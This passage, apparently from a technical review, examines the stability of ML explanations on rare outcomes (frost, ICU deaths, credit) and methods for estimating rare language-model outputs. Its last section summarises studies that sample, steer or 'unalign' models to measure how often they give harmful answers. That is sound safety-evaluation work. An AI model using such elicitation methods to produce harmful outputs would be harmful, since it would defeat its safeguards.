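where $TP$ is the number of rare cases the model catches, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of rare cases it misses. On staff attrition, the random forest's accuracy of 83.7% and F1 score of 0.172 imply that it caught about 5 of the 47 leavers in the test set. After SMOTE it caught about 11, while its stability fell from 0.936 to 0.772. Equally good predictions can also come with different stability. CatBoost without SMOTE had the same F1 score as the random forest with it, 0.333, but a stability of 0.961. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) likewise concludes that good predictions alone do not make a credit model reliable.

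Văduva and colleagues probably overstate stability for people near the average. Their algorithm standardizes each feature before adding noise, so the noise is proportional to a person's distance from the average. If incomes average €50,000 with a standard deviation of €20,000, 3% noise for someone who earns €52,000 is about €60, whereas 3% of their actual income is €1,560.

### Predicting frost in Poland

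Frost damages crops, but it is rare in the growing season. In *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict frost from eight weather variables. The data came from spring and summer days in Polish municipalities between 2009 and 2024, and insurance records showed where and when frost had occurred. Only 1% of the cases were frosts, about 2,500 in the training set and 300 in the test set.

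A network that never predicted frost would be right 99% of the time but have an F1 score of zero for frost. The trained network's F1 score on the test set was 0.51, or about 1.9 errors for every frost it correctly predicted. If it missed as many frosts as it falsely predicted, it caught about 153 of the 300 frosts and raised about 147 false alarms.

Even this score may overstate how well the network would perform in a new season. Vascotto and colleagues put all the days from one municipality in the same set, but a single cold night can affect many municipalities, so the network may have trained on some of the nights it was tested on.

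### Realistic and random neighbors

To test whether the explanations were stable, they compared each case's explanation with those of 100 slightly altered copies, called neighbors. The simplest way to make a neighbor is to add random noise to each feature separately. Instead, they used a method from their earlier paper, *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024):

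1. Divide the validation data into clusters of about ten cases and find the most central case in each, called its medoid.
2. Find the cluster that the case to be explained belongs to, and pick at random one of the five medoids nearest to that cluster's own.
3. Move each feature a small part of the way toward its value in the chosen medoid, 5% on average.
4. Discard the neighbor if the network's prediction changes from frost to no frost or the reverse.

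Random noise can produce weather that rarely occurs. Suppose two features are the day's minimum and average temperatures, with a correlation of 0.95. Raising one by 0.2 standard deviations and lowering the other by 0.2 changes the gap between them by 1.3 times the gap's usual standard deviation. Moving both features toward their values on a real day mostly preserves the relationship.

Integrated gradients became less stable with random neighbors, and its stability fell more for frosts than for other days. This fits the idea that the network has learned only a small region of frost weather, so random noise easily pushes a frost case into conditions that were rare in its training data. The size of the changes may also matter, because moving 5% of the way to a similar day can be a very small step, and smaller steps would make any method look more stable.

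The realistic neighbors are not always more informative. The 2024 paper tested whether stability could predict which cases three different networks would agree on. On the census income data, stability measured with random neighbors predicted this better, with an AUC of 0.83 against 0.70 for realistic neighbors (0.5 is chance). On home-equity credit data, the realistic neighbors gave slightly better predictions, at 0.66 against 0.63.

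### How stable the frost explanations were

Vascotto and colleagues defined robustness as the average rank correlation between a case's explanation and those of its neighbors. They defined consistency as the rank correlation between the case's explanation and an average of its neighbors' explanations that gives closer neighbors more weight.

| Method | Robustness | Standard deviation between cases | Consistency |
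|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 97.7% | 2.3 points | 99.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 89.3% | 8.4 points | 97.6% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 76.8% | 15.7 points | 89.9% |
| Combination of all three | 79.0% | 12.6 points | 89.2% |

For eight features without ties, the rank correlation is $1-\sum d^2/84$, where $d$ is how many places each feature moves. Swapping two adjacent features gives 0.976, so DeepLIFT's rankings changed by about one such swap per neighbor. Exchanging the first and fourth features gives 0.786, which is close to relevance propagation's average. The measure treats all positions equally, so it can't show whether the changes affected the main reasons for a prediction or features that hardly mattered.

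Sampling noise is unlikely to explain why relevance propagation scored 12.6 points below integrated gradients. Even if the 300 frosts came from only 30 independent cold nights, the standard error for relevance propagation would be about 3 points. Relevance propagation also scored about 2 points below the combination, but that difference could be noise.

### When every score is zero

Relevance propagation sometimes gave all eight features a score of exactly zero. The cause was the method, which had lost the signal on its way back through the network. Under the rule that Vascotto and colleagues used, neuron $j$ receives the following relevance from the next layer:

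$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon+\sum_{j'}a_{j'}w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{jk}$ is its connection weight to neuron $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the contributions to a neuron add up to 0.001 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, only 9% of its relevance passes back. After five such layers, about six millionths of the original relevance would remain. If every neuron in a layer is inactive, no relevance passes back.

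They chose this rule because it caused the fewest lost signals on the frost data. In the 2024 study, they chose a different rule for the same reason, so the best rule depends on the dataset. An analyst can detect the failure by adding up the scores, because their sum should equal the network's output. For example, the explanation has failed if the output is 0.6 but the scores add up to zero.

All-zero explanations also create a problem for the robustness measure. A rank correlation divides by the standard deviation of the ranks, which is zero when all the scores are tied, so the correlation is undefined. The frost study does not report how it handled such cases, and the choice could matter a lot. If 10% of cases had undefined correlations and the others averaged 0.85, leaving them out would give a robustness of 85%. Counting them as zero would give 76.5%, and counting identical all-zero explanations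 as perfect agreement would give 86.5%.

A zero for a single feature is harder to spot. According to the 2024 paper, all three methods give a score of zero to any feature whose input value is zero. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, this follows from the usual baseline of zero. The frost study used standardized features, so an input of zero means an average value. A day with average humidity would therefore get a humidity score of zero, just as an average income gets a Shapley value of zero in a linear model.

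Combining methods can create further false zeros. In an example from Vascotto and colleagues, three methods give a feature scores of $v$, $v$ and $-2v$. The average is zero, although every method scores the feature as important. Their combined explanation avoids this by averaging ranks, with a penalty when the scores differ in sign. Their later paper, *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), combines explanations from three kinds of model but averages the scores directly, so the problem can return.

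### Stable explanations of wrong predictions

A method that ranked the features identically for every case would get a robustness of 100% regardless of how the network made its predictions, so DeepLIFT's 97.7% doesn't show that its scores are right. An explanation can also describe the network accurately and still be wrong about frost, because the network is often wrong. For a false alarm, a correct explanation would identify the weather variables that led the network to predict frost, and a farmer should not read them as causes of frost.

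The frost study reports one average for all frosts, both those the network predicted and those it missed. Since it missed many, some of the explanations probably describe why it predicted no frost.

Unstable explanations can sometimes help identify doubtful predictions. In the home-equity data from the 2024 study, the three networks agreed on 82% of applicants with stable explanations and 56% of those with unstable ones. When classifying types of dry bean, they agreed on about 95% of both groups. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is correct when the outcome is rare, because networks trained on the same few frosts can make the same mistakes.

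Vascotto and colleagues suggest that averaging over neighbors makes an explanation more informative, since it adds realistic data to a class that has little. The high consistency scores show that this averaging rarely changes the ranking much. But the neighbors' explanations come from the same network, and the method keeps only neighbors that leave the network's prediction unchanged, so if the network misses a frost, it misses the neighbors too. With 100 neighbors per frost, the method yields about 30,000 explanations from only 300 frosts.

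## Reading trends from a few patients in a SHAP plot

The frost study averaged explanations over hundreds of rare cases, but doctors reading a SHAP plot may draw conclusions from one patient, or from four or five.

The usual plot is a beeswarm plot, which has one row for each variable and one dot in each row for each patient. A dot's horizontal position shows the variable's score for that patient, and its color shows the variable's value (SHAP documentation, *beeswarm plot*). Dots pile up where many patients have similar scores.

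Suppose red means old and blue means young. If most red dots in the age row are to the right of zero and most blue dots are to the left, age tends to raise the predicted risk. A red dot far to the left is an outlier, an old patient whose age apparently lowered the predicted risk.

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) interpret a SHAP plot of 1,189 heart-disease records. High values of one exercise electrocardiogram measurement had clearly positive scores, and low values had clearly negative ones. Scores for fasting blood sugar clustered near zero, so they concluded that it contributed little. They warn that a variable with a low average score can still be critical for a small subgroup, whose few dots are easy to miss among the rest.

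The order of the rows adds to this problem. By default, the software sorts variables by mean absolute score, so a variable with rare but large effects can rank low. It can sort by the largest absolute score instead, but then a single bad estimate can put a variable at the top.

Few medical researchers check what they see in these plots. *CLE-SH* (2024) surveyed recent medical papers and found only one that applied statistics to SHAP scores, though not to validate them. It also found that 81.8% of papers had no dependence plot, which shows a variable's scores against its values. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends looking at such curves because a beeswarm plot flattens each one into a single row.

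### Balancing deaths and survivals

In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022), Liu, Ning and colleagues suspected that many outliers in medical plots are artifacts of rare outcomes. They used records of 44,918 intensive-care patients, 8.8% of whom died in the hospital. A neural network predicted death from 21 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory tests. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, was 0.827.

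They argued that background data made up mostly of survivors set too low a starting point, which probably exaggerates the scores of patients who died. Survivors also dominate the plot. Their remedy has two steps:

1. Draw background data in which half the patients died and half survived.
2. Explain every patient who died but only about as many survivors, drawn from three clusters so that different kinds of survivor are represented.

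The second step cut the number of explained patients from 8,982 to 1,579 and the computing time from 17 minutes to under 4.

On the original plot, Liu and colleagues marked 14 dots that broke the trend in their rows. Balancing the background removed 11 of them, and balancing the explained patients removed two more. The last dot belonged to a patient with very high chloride, whom they judged a likely true outlier.

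They also tested whether balancing improved the ranking of variables. For each ranking, they trained new networks on only the top 3 variables, the top 4, and so on up to 20.

| Variables used | AUC, original ranking | AUC, balanced ranking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0.733 | 0.747 | 0.014 |
| Top 4 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.014 |
| Top 5 | 0.772 | 0.775 | 0.003 |
| Top 6 | 0.785 | 0.787 | 0.002 |
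| Top 7 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.007 |
| Top 8 | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.005 |
| Top 9 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0 |
| Top 10 | 0.811 | 0.814 | 0.003 |
| Top 11 | 0.814 | 0.820 | 0.006 |
| Top 12 | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Top 13 | 0.827 | 0.826 | −0.001 |
| Top 14 to 20 | 0.829 to 0.833 | 0.829 to 0.833 | 0 |

The 95% interval for the full model's AUC was 0.814 to 0.841, so even the largest gain is about as big as the margin of error on a single AUC. This does not settle whether the gain is real, because testing both networks on the same patients cancels some of the error in the difference. If the three-variable networks have the same standard error as the full model, about 0.007, and their errors are independent, the gain of 0.014 has an interval from −0.005 to 0.033. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the interval is 0.005 to 0.023. A bootstrap of the difference would show which interval is more accurate,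 but it would leave out the variation from retraining the networks.

Liu and colleagues may also have explained different patients from the ones they report. They put 10% of the data in a validation set and 20% in a test set, and say they explained the validation patients. But the 8,982 patients they explained make up 20% of the data. If these were the test patients, the rankings and the AUCs came from the same patients.

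Even a real gain would be only indirect evidence that the scores improved. SHAP describes how one network uses all 21 variables together, so the three variables with the highest scores may not be the best set of three predictors. If two blood-pressure readings contain nearly the same information, both may score highly even though a small model needs only one.

### One patient against two baselines

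A patient's SHAP scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the background data, so changing the background changes the total. Suppose the network predicts a 30% risk of death. If the background average is 8.8%, the scores add up to +21.2 percentage points and explain why the risk is high. If the average is 50%, they add up to −20 points and explain why the same 30% risk is low.

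Both totals are correct. The first compares the patient with a typical intensive-care patient, and the second with a group in which half died. As with the rejected loan applicant, the right comparison depends on what the reader wants to know. A doctor who wants to know how a patient differs from survivors could use only survivors as the background.

Individual scores change too. Merrick and Taly show that a score against a group is the average of the scores against its individual members. If a share $w$ of the background patients died, the score for variable $j$ is therefore

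$$\phi_j=w\,\phi_j^{\text{died}}+(1-w)\,\phi_j^{\text{survived}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the average scores against background patients who died and against those who survived. Suppose a patient's chloride scores 0.15 against the first group and −0.10 against the second. With 8.8% deaths in the background, the score is −0.078. With 50%, it is 0.025. A dot could move from one side of zero to the other in this way without any correction of a mistake.

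The two baselines in the study were probably closer together than 8.8% and 50%, because a baseline is an average prediction rather than a death rate. To compensate for the rarity of deaths, Liu and colleagues gave each death a weight of 0.92 in training and each survival a weight of 0.08. This inflates the predictions. A network that fitted these weights well would give a patient with a true risk of 8.8% a prediction of

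$$\frac{0.92\times0.088}{0.92\times0.088+0.08\times0.912}\approx0.53$$

If predictions averaged 0.70 for patients who died and 0.34 for survivors, the original baseline would be 0.37 and the balanced one 0.52. Every patient's total would then fall by 15 points instead of 41.

*RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of background data has a negligible effect as long as the background resembles the training data. But balancing breaks that condition by raising the share of deaths from 8.8% to 50%. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline with the scores because the question being answered depends on the baseline.

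Balancing the explained patients has a clearer benefit. Suppose one variable has a mean absolute score of 0.10 among patients who died and 0.01 among survivors, while another has 0.03 in both groups. The first variable averages 0.018 in the original mix, which ranks it below the second, and 0.055 in a balanced mix, which ranks it above. The balanced ranking is more useful to a reader who cares mainly about deaths, but it no longer describes the average patient.

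### Why the marked dots vanished

In a model that adds up a separate effect for each variable, patients with the same chloride level would get the same chloride score. Changing the background would shift every chloride score by the same amount, so it could not remove an outlier. The 11 dots must therefore have rejoined the trend because of interactions between variables or approximation error in Deep SHAP, the fast method that Liu and colleagues used.

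The choice of background sample may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues picked the dots by eye because they looked extreme on one plot, and extreme dots tend to move back toward the trend when anything random changes. For example, if half the variance around the trend comes from the background sample, a dot four standard deviations from the trend would be only two away, on average, with a fresh sample. Drawing a second unbalanced background of the same size would show how many of the 14 dots still disappear without balancing. Counting new outliers on the balanced plot would also help, since following only the marked dots would miss any outliers that balancing created.

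The two dots that vanished in the second step need a different explanation, because this step changed only which patients appeared on the plot. A SHAP score depends on the model, the patient and the background data, all of which stayed the same. The two patients were either left out or looked less unusual among the remaining dots. The plot kept every patient who died but only about 10% of survivors. If both patients survived, and each had a 10% chance of being kept, the chance that both were left out is about 81%. Liu and colleagues describe these points as corrected, but balancing the explained patients does not change their scores.

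They repeated the analysis with Gradient SHAP, another method for neural networks. This time they marked only five dots, and none remained after both steps. The second method therefore did not confirm the chloride outlier.

### The patient with high chloride

This patient had the fourth-highest chloride level among the explained patients, in the top 0.25%, and a much higher chloride score than the others in the top ten. Liu and colleagues changed only the patient's chloride level, replacing it with that of the most similar patient, which was in the top 22.5%. The chloride score became negative, like those of other patients with high chloride.

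This is better evidence than the dot staying on the plot, because it tests the model directly. It shows that the network responds differently to very high chloride than to moderately high chloride in this patient. An even simpler check would be to compare the two predicted risks, which do not depend on the background data.

Neither check can show whether the network is right about the patient. If chloride levels are distributed similarly in the training data, only about 80 of the roughly 31,400 training patients had a level this high. At the average death rate, about seven of them would have died. The network could have learned a real danger from those cases or fitted a few unusual ones. Training it several more times would show whether the outlier appears only in this network, and the patient's records could reveal a measurement error.

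Ten patients are also too few to estimate precisely how common such outliers are. With one outlier in ten, the exact 95% confidence interval for their share runs from 0.3% to 45%.

### How many patients make a trend

Suppose a doctor looks at four patients with very high chloride and sees that the score rises with the chloride level. Four scores can occur in 24 orders, and two of these are perfect trends, one rising and one falling. If chloride had nothing to do with the scores, a perfect trend would appear with probability 2/24, or 0.083. This is the p-value of a two-sided permutation test, so a trend across only four patients can never reach the usual 5% threshold.

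A perfect trend across five patients is unlikely to arise by chance in any one row, because only 2 of the 120 possible orders are strictly increasing or decreasing. But a reader who looks at all 21 rows of a beeswarm plot has 21 chances to see such a trend. The last column of the table assumes that the variables are independent.

| Patients in perfect order | p-value for one variable | Chance of a perfect trend in at least one of 21 variables |
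|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.083 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.017 | 30% |
| 6 | 0.003 | 6% |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 0.8% |

In real data, some variables are related, such as the three measures of blood pressure, so the chance would usually be somewhat lower. With Bonferroni's correction for 21 tests, a perfect trend needs at least seven patients to be significant, and a trend with two neighboring patients out of order needs at least eight.

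These figures also assume that the reader chose the patients before seeing their scores. Otherwise a trend is easy to find, because any 17 patients with different levels and different scores include at least five whose scores only rise or only fall as the level increases.

The scores may also not be independent. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same 44,918 records as hospital admissions, so some people may appear more than once. All the scores also come from one network. If it has learned a false pattern at high chloride levels, the scores of every patient at those levels will reflect it, and plotting more patients will only make the false trend look more convincing.

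### The size of the background data

The background dataset can also be too small. The documentation for SHAP's deep-learning explainer describes 100 background cases as good and 1,000 as very good. In 95% of random samples of 100 intensive-care patients, between 4 and 14 patients would have died, so the baseline would vary from sample to sample.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by drawing 100 random backgrounds of each size and explaining 13,476 records with each one. For chloride, the variances of the individual scores summed to 67.52 with 100 background cases and 3.17 with 1,000, which gives a typical standard deviation per patient of about 0.07 and 0.015, respectively. They used absolute scores, which understates the variation wherever a score changed sign. Some of the variation would not create outliers, because a new background shifts many patients' scores together.

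Rankings of variables also became more stable, but they remained least stable in the middle. Yuan and colleagues divided the ranking into quarters and compared the exact order within each, on a scale where 1 means identical. With 1,000 background cases, agreement was 0.66 in the top quarter, 0.48 and 0.62 in the middle two, and 0.82 in the bottom quarter. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues changed the background, the most and least important variables hardly moved.

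More recent results show that even the highest-ranked features can change between runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained a neural network's predictions on the Give Me Some Credit data, where defaults are rare. They ran SHAP five times for each borrower, each time with a different random background of 100 cases. Two runs for the same borrower disagreed about the three most important features 49% of the time and about the single most important feature 43% of the time. With 1,600 background cases, disagreement about the top three fell to 19%.

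Results on the other datasets show that rarity alone does not explain this. On a small diabetes dataset, the most important feature differed in only 6% of comparisons. The sizes of the scores also changed very little, even on the credit data. As with nearly tied edges in a circuit, an unstable ranking does not always mean the scores are badly wrong.

A background that gives more stable scores is not necessarily better. Hwang and colleagues also tried summarizing the training data with cluster centers, which made repeated runs agree more closely. But for a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed from those found with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, versus 6% with random backgrounds. The cluster centers changed the quantity being estimated, as a balanced background does.

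A researcher who wants many deaths in the background can avoid this by weighting the patients. If half of the background patients died, giving them 8.8% of the total weight and the survivors 91.2% restores the original target. This follows from the formula for combining the two groups' scores.

### When the dots and the model disagree

A clear trend across many dots can still mislead a doctor about an individual patient. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 43-year-old whose age has a score of −0.22 and a 53-year-old whose age has a score of zero. A doctor might conclude that the first patient's predicted risk would rise with age. In one of the paper's examples, the age scores of similar patients rise with age, but raising only the patient's age lowers the predicted risk.

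This can happen because age also affects the scores of other variables. If ten more years raise the age score by 0.20 but lower the score for chest pain during exercise by 0.30, the predicted risk falls by 0.10, even though the age row shows only the increase.

Günther and colleagues propose a check based on the 50 patients most similar to the one in question. They vary each patient's age, record how the prediction changes, and draw the largest and smallest changes as lines around the trend. If the two lines are far apart, the plot does not show how the model responds to age. At any given age, the change for another similar patient would fall outside the lines about 4% of the time, so they are approximate limits.

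### Intervals for trends

Other researchers have added bands to show how much the scores vary. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of background light in Hubble telescope images, shades the 90th-percentile range of scores around each value of a variable. It recommends caution wherever the scatter is large, even if the overall trend looks significant. It also notes that scatter is often worst at the extremes, which is where a reader of a medical plot would look for patients with very high chloride.

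Such a band shows the spread of individual scores. A confidence interval for the trend is harder to calculate because the model is an estimate. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) develops intervals for a variable's mean absolute score and mean squared score in the population. It shows that simply averaging the scores from a fitted model gives a biased estimate unless the model's error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which the paper calls unattainable. Its method corrects for errors in both the model and the SHAP scores.

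Scores near zero need special treatment here too, because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where the usual calculation fails. Whitehouse and colleagues replace the absolute value with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows.

These intervals apply to a whole row of the plot. For the trend at a single value, such as a chloride level in the top 0.25%, the paper cites an earlier method by Miftachov and colleagues that averages over nearby values. Its intervals narrow more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. At a rate of $n^{-2/5}$, which is typical of such smoothing methods, halving the width takes 5.7 times as many patients, compared with four times as many at $1/\sqrt n$.

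Another approach builds the uncertainty into the model. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) calculates a 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, for each individual Shapley value. It tests these intervals on simulated datasets of 500, 1,000 and 3,000 observations by counting how often they exclude zero for variables that have no effect.

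*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* measures how far a decision tree's SHAP scores could move if a few more cases with unknown outcomes were added to the data. A tree bases each prediction on the training cases in one of its final groups. If a group contains five patients, two of whom died, its death rate is 40%. Adding two more patients could lower that rate to 29% or raise it to 57%. In a group of 500 patients with 200 deaths, adding two patients could move the rate only to between 39.8% and 40.2%.

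## Language-model outputs too rare to sample

A language model may be capable of a dangerous output that nobody has seen. An output with a probability of one in a billion would probably not appear in a million test runs, but a model that answers a billion queries a day would produce it about once a day. Before researchers can explain such an output, they have to estimate how likely it is and find examples of it.

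### Estimating a probability from zero sightings

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the problem in a simple form. A model receives random inputs, and the question is how often a particular token $t$ will be its top prediction:

$$p=\Pr_{x\sim D}\bigl[M(x)=t\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of inputs and $M(x)$ is the model's top prediction for input $x$. The model always gives the same prediction for the same input, so all the randomness comes from the inputs.

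They used small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, such as random English words and fragments of Python code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to establish the true probabilities. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and gave each estimation method only about 65,500 runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would return zero for most of these tokens. By the rule of three, a count of zero would only put a token's probability below about $5\times10^{-5}$, and all the target tokens were chosen from below that level.

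Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $Q$, under which the target output is more common, and weights each success to correct for the change:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{D(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1\bigl[M(x_i)=t\bigr]$$

Suppose the output appears only when the input ends with two particular tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, so its true probability is one in a million. If $Q$ raises the probability of each token to 0.5, a quarter of the samples will produce the output. Each of those samples has a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^2=0.000004$, and a quarter of that is one in a million, which matches the true probability.

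Wu and Hilton built $Q$ in two ways. One method uses gradients to score every possible token at every position by how much it favors the target output, then samples high-scoring tokens more often. It treats positions separately, so it can miss a target output that depends on a combination of tokens. The other method takes a random walk through the inputs, replacing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs that favor the target output. Both methods return zero if they never find an input that produces the target output.

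Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find one. The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, has four steps:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and save the final activations from each run.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts, one along a direction that strongly favors the target token and one containing everything else.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives $n^2$ artificial activations.
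4. Calculate the share of these that would make the target token the top prediction.

With 65,500 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is right only if the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton made them uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. When they gave the method many more runs, its accuracy improved and then leveled off below that of importance sampling, so most of the remaining error came from the approximation, not from having too few runs. A simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token and the top-ranked token, then calculates the chance that the gap closes.

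They scored each estimate by its ratio to the true probability, with a loss of

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
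| Extrapolation, recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still rough. In the four-layer model, the random walk's squared error on a log scale corresponds to an error of a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for a constant guess.

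Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because some outputs are practically impossible to find by searching. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the model's output as random.

### Multilevel splitting and the choice of penalty

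*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) applies a method called GA-AMLS to the same models and inputs. It uses multilevel splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones. If a tenth of the samples pass each of nine levels, the estimated probability is $0.1^9=10^{-9}$.

The samples are activations drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's real activations. Each sample's level is the target token's lead over its strongest competitor, and this lead starts out negative. The method discards the samples with the lowest levels, copies the others, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the current level. It repeats this until the level reaches zero, where the target becomes the top prediction.

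More samples can't correct a badly fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, mostly on hexadecimal text, to a poor fit in the tails. The method can also reach activations that no real text would produce.

They also changed how to score the estimates. The earlier loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. The new loss is

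$$\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They then rescale the loss so that the same relative error gives about the same loss at any probability. With $\alpha=1.5$, a tenfold overestimate or underestimate gives a loss of about 3. With $\alpha=2$ and no $\varepsilon$, the rescaled loss is the same as the earlier loss.

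The best method depended on the choice of $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1.5$, GA-AMLS did best in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as recombined activations in the two-layer model. With $\alpha=2$, recombined activations did better than GA-AMLS because they tend to overestimate, which this setting penalizes lightly. Someone who mainly fears missing a danger might reasonably prefer recombined activations even though they are less accurate.

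Importance sampling did poorly on this measure because it often returned zero. With the $\varepsilon$ they used for $\alpha=1.5$, the penalty for a zero is about 30 for a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ and about 3,400 for one with a probability of $10^{-5}$. A single zero for a token with a probability of $10^{-5}$ would add 13 to the average over 256 tokens, more than four times the average penalty if every estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

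The true probabilities are also uncertain. A token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives its estimated probability a relative standard error of 48%. For the rarest tokens, a method could therefore score worse because the estimate it is compared with is inaccurate. Parulekar and Liu found that this noise was small compared with the methods' own errors.

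### Rare answers to an ordinary prompt

People usually run language models with some randomness, so one prompt can produce many different answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling.

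One method estimates the probability of a harmful answer from fewer samples by adding a steering vector to the model's activations, which makes harmful answers more common, and then correcting for the change with importance weights. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. Rewording one request to Llama-3.1-8B raised the estimated probability from $1.4\times10^{-7}$ to $1.4\times10^{-3}$. Ordinary sampling can confirm the higher figure but not the lower one, because even 10,000 harmless answers would show only that the probability is below about $3\times10^{-4}$.

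*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested its estimates on events whose probabilities could be established independently, down to $10^{-9}$. Most of these events were a particular token appearing somewhere in the output. At every step, a language model computes a probability for every token, including those it does not choose. Adding up the target token's probabilities, up to and including the step where it first appears, gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that it appears in an output. This sum can be computed even for an output where the token never appears. If the target has a probability of $2\times10^{-11}$ at each of 50 steps, the estimate from that output is $10^{-9}$.

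Their method retrains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original, and uses the copy for importance sampling. For events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation used to train the copy. Individual estimates were still imprecise. With 128 samples from GPT-2 small, 95% of estimates for such events fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model instead of training a copy. They repeatedly shift sampling effort to unfinished answers for which the model's internal activations suggest that the event is coming.

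These methods also produce examples, which may not be what the researcher expected. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) looked for hard-to-read text from a small model trained on children's stories. They repeatedly cut a story at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the result according to a readability formula. The formula uses letters per word and words per sentence, and many of the most extreme stories contained nonsense such as "Trurururu". Explaining those outputs would show why the model repeats itself, not how it writes sophisticated prose.

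The probabilities from this search are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the search length, some estimates in the tails changed by nearly 100%. Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities below about $10^{-5}$, and it never found one.

A rare output's probability also depends on the prompts, much as a SHAP score depends on its background data. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model's response to a random 40-token prompt would reach 20,000 tokens. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the probability was 0.545 with prompts based on its own vocabulary and 0.009 with prompts based on that of Qwen3-0.6B. They caution that neither figure estimates how often this would happen with real users.

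Eshra and colleagues' method needs only a model's responses, so it also works on commercial models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, it narrowed the prompts to the most extreme tenth three times in a row, and about a third of the final 1,000 samples reached the threshold. The estimated probability is $0.1^3\times0.335=0.000335$, from 3,700 evaluations. Ordinary sampling with the same budget would have found about one such response. They compared the method with ordinary sampling only for more common events, where the two agreed.

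### Scores on the probability scale

Once researchers have examples of a rare output, they can ask which parts of the model contributed to it. The scores may all look like zero simply because they measure changes in probability. If $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the output's log-odds, then

$$\frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p),\qquad\frac{d\ln p}{dz}=1-p$$

At a probability of one in a million, the first gradient is about one in a million and the second is about 1. The next table shows the effect of a component that multiplies the odds of an output by ten.

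| Probability without it | Probability with it | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.409 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.082 | 2.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | 2.30 |

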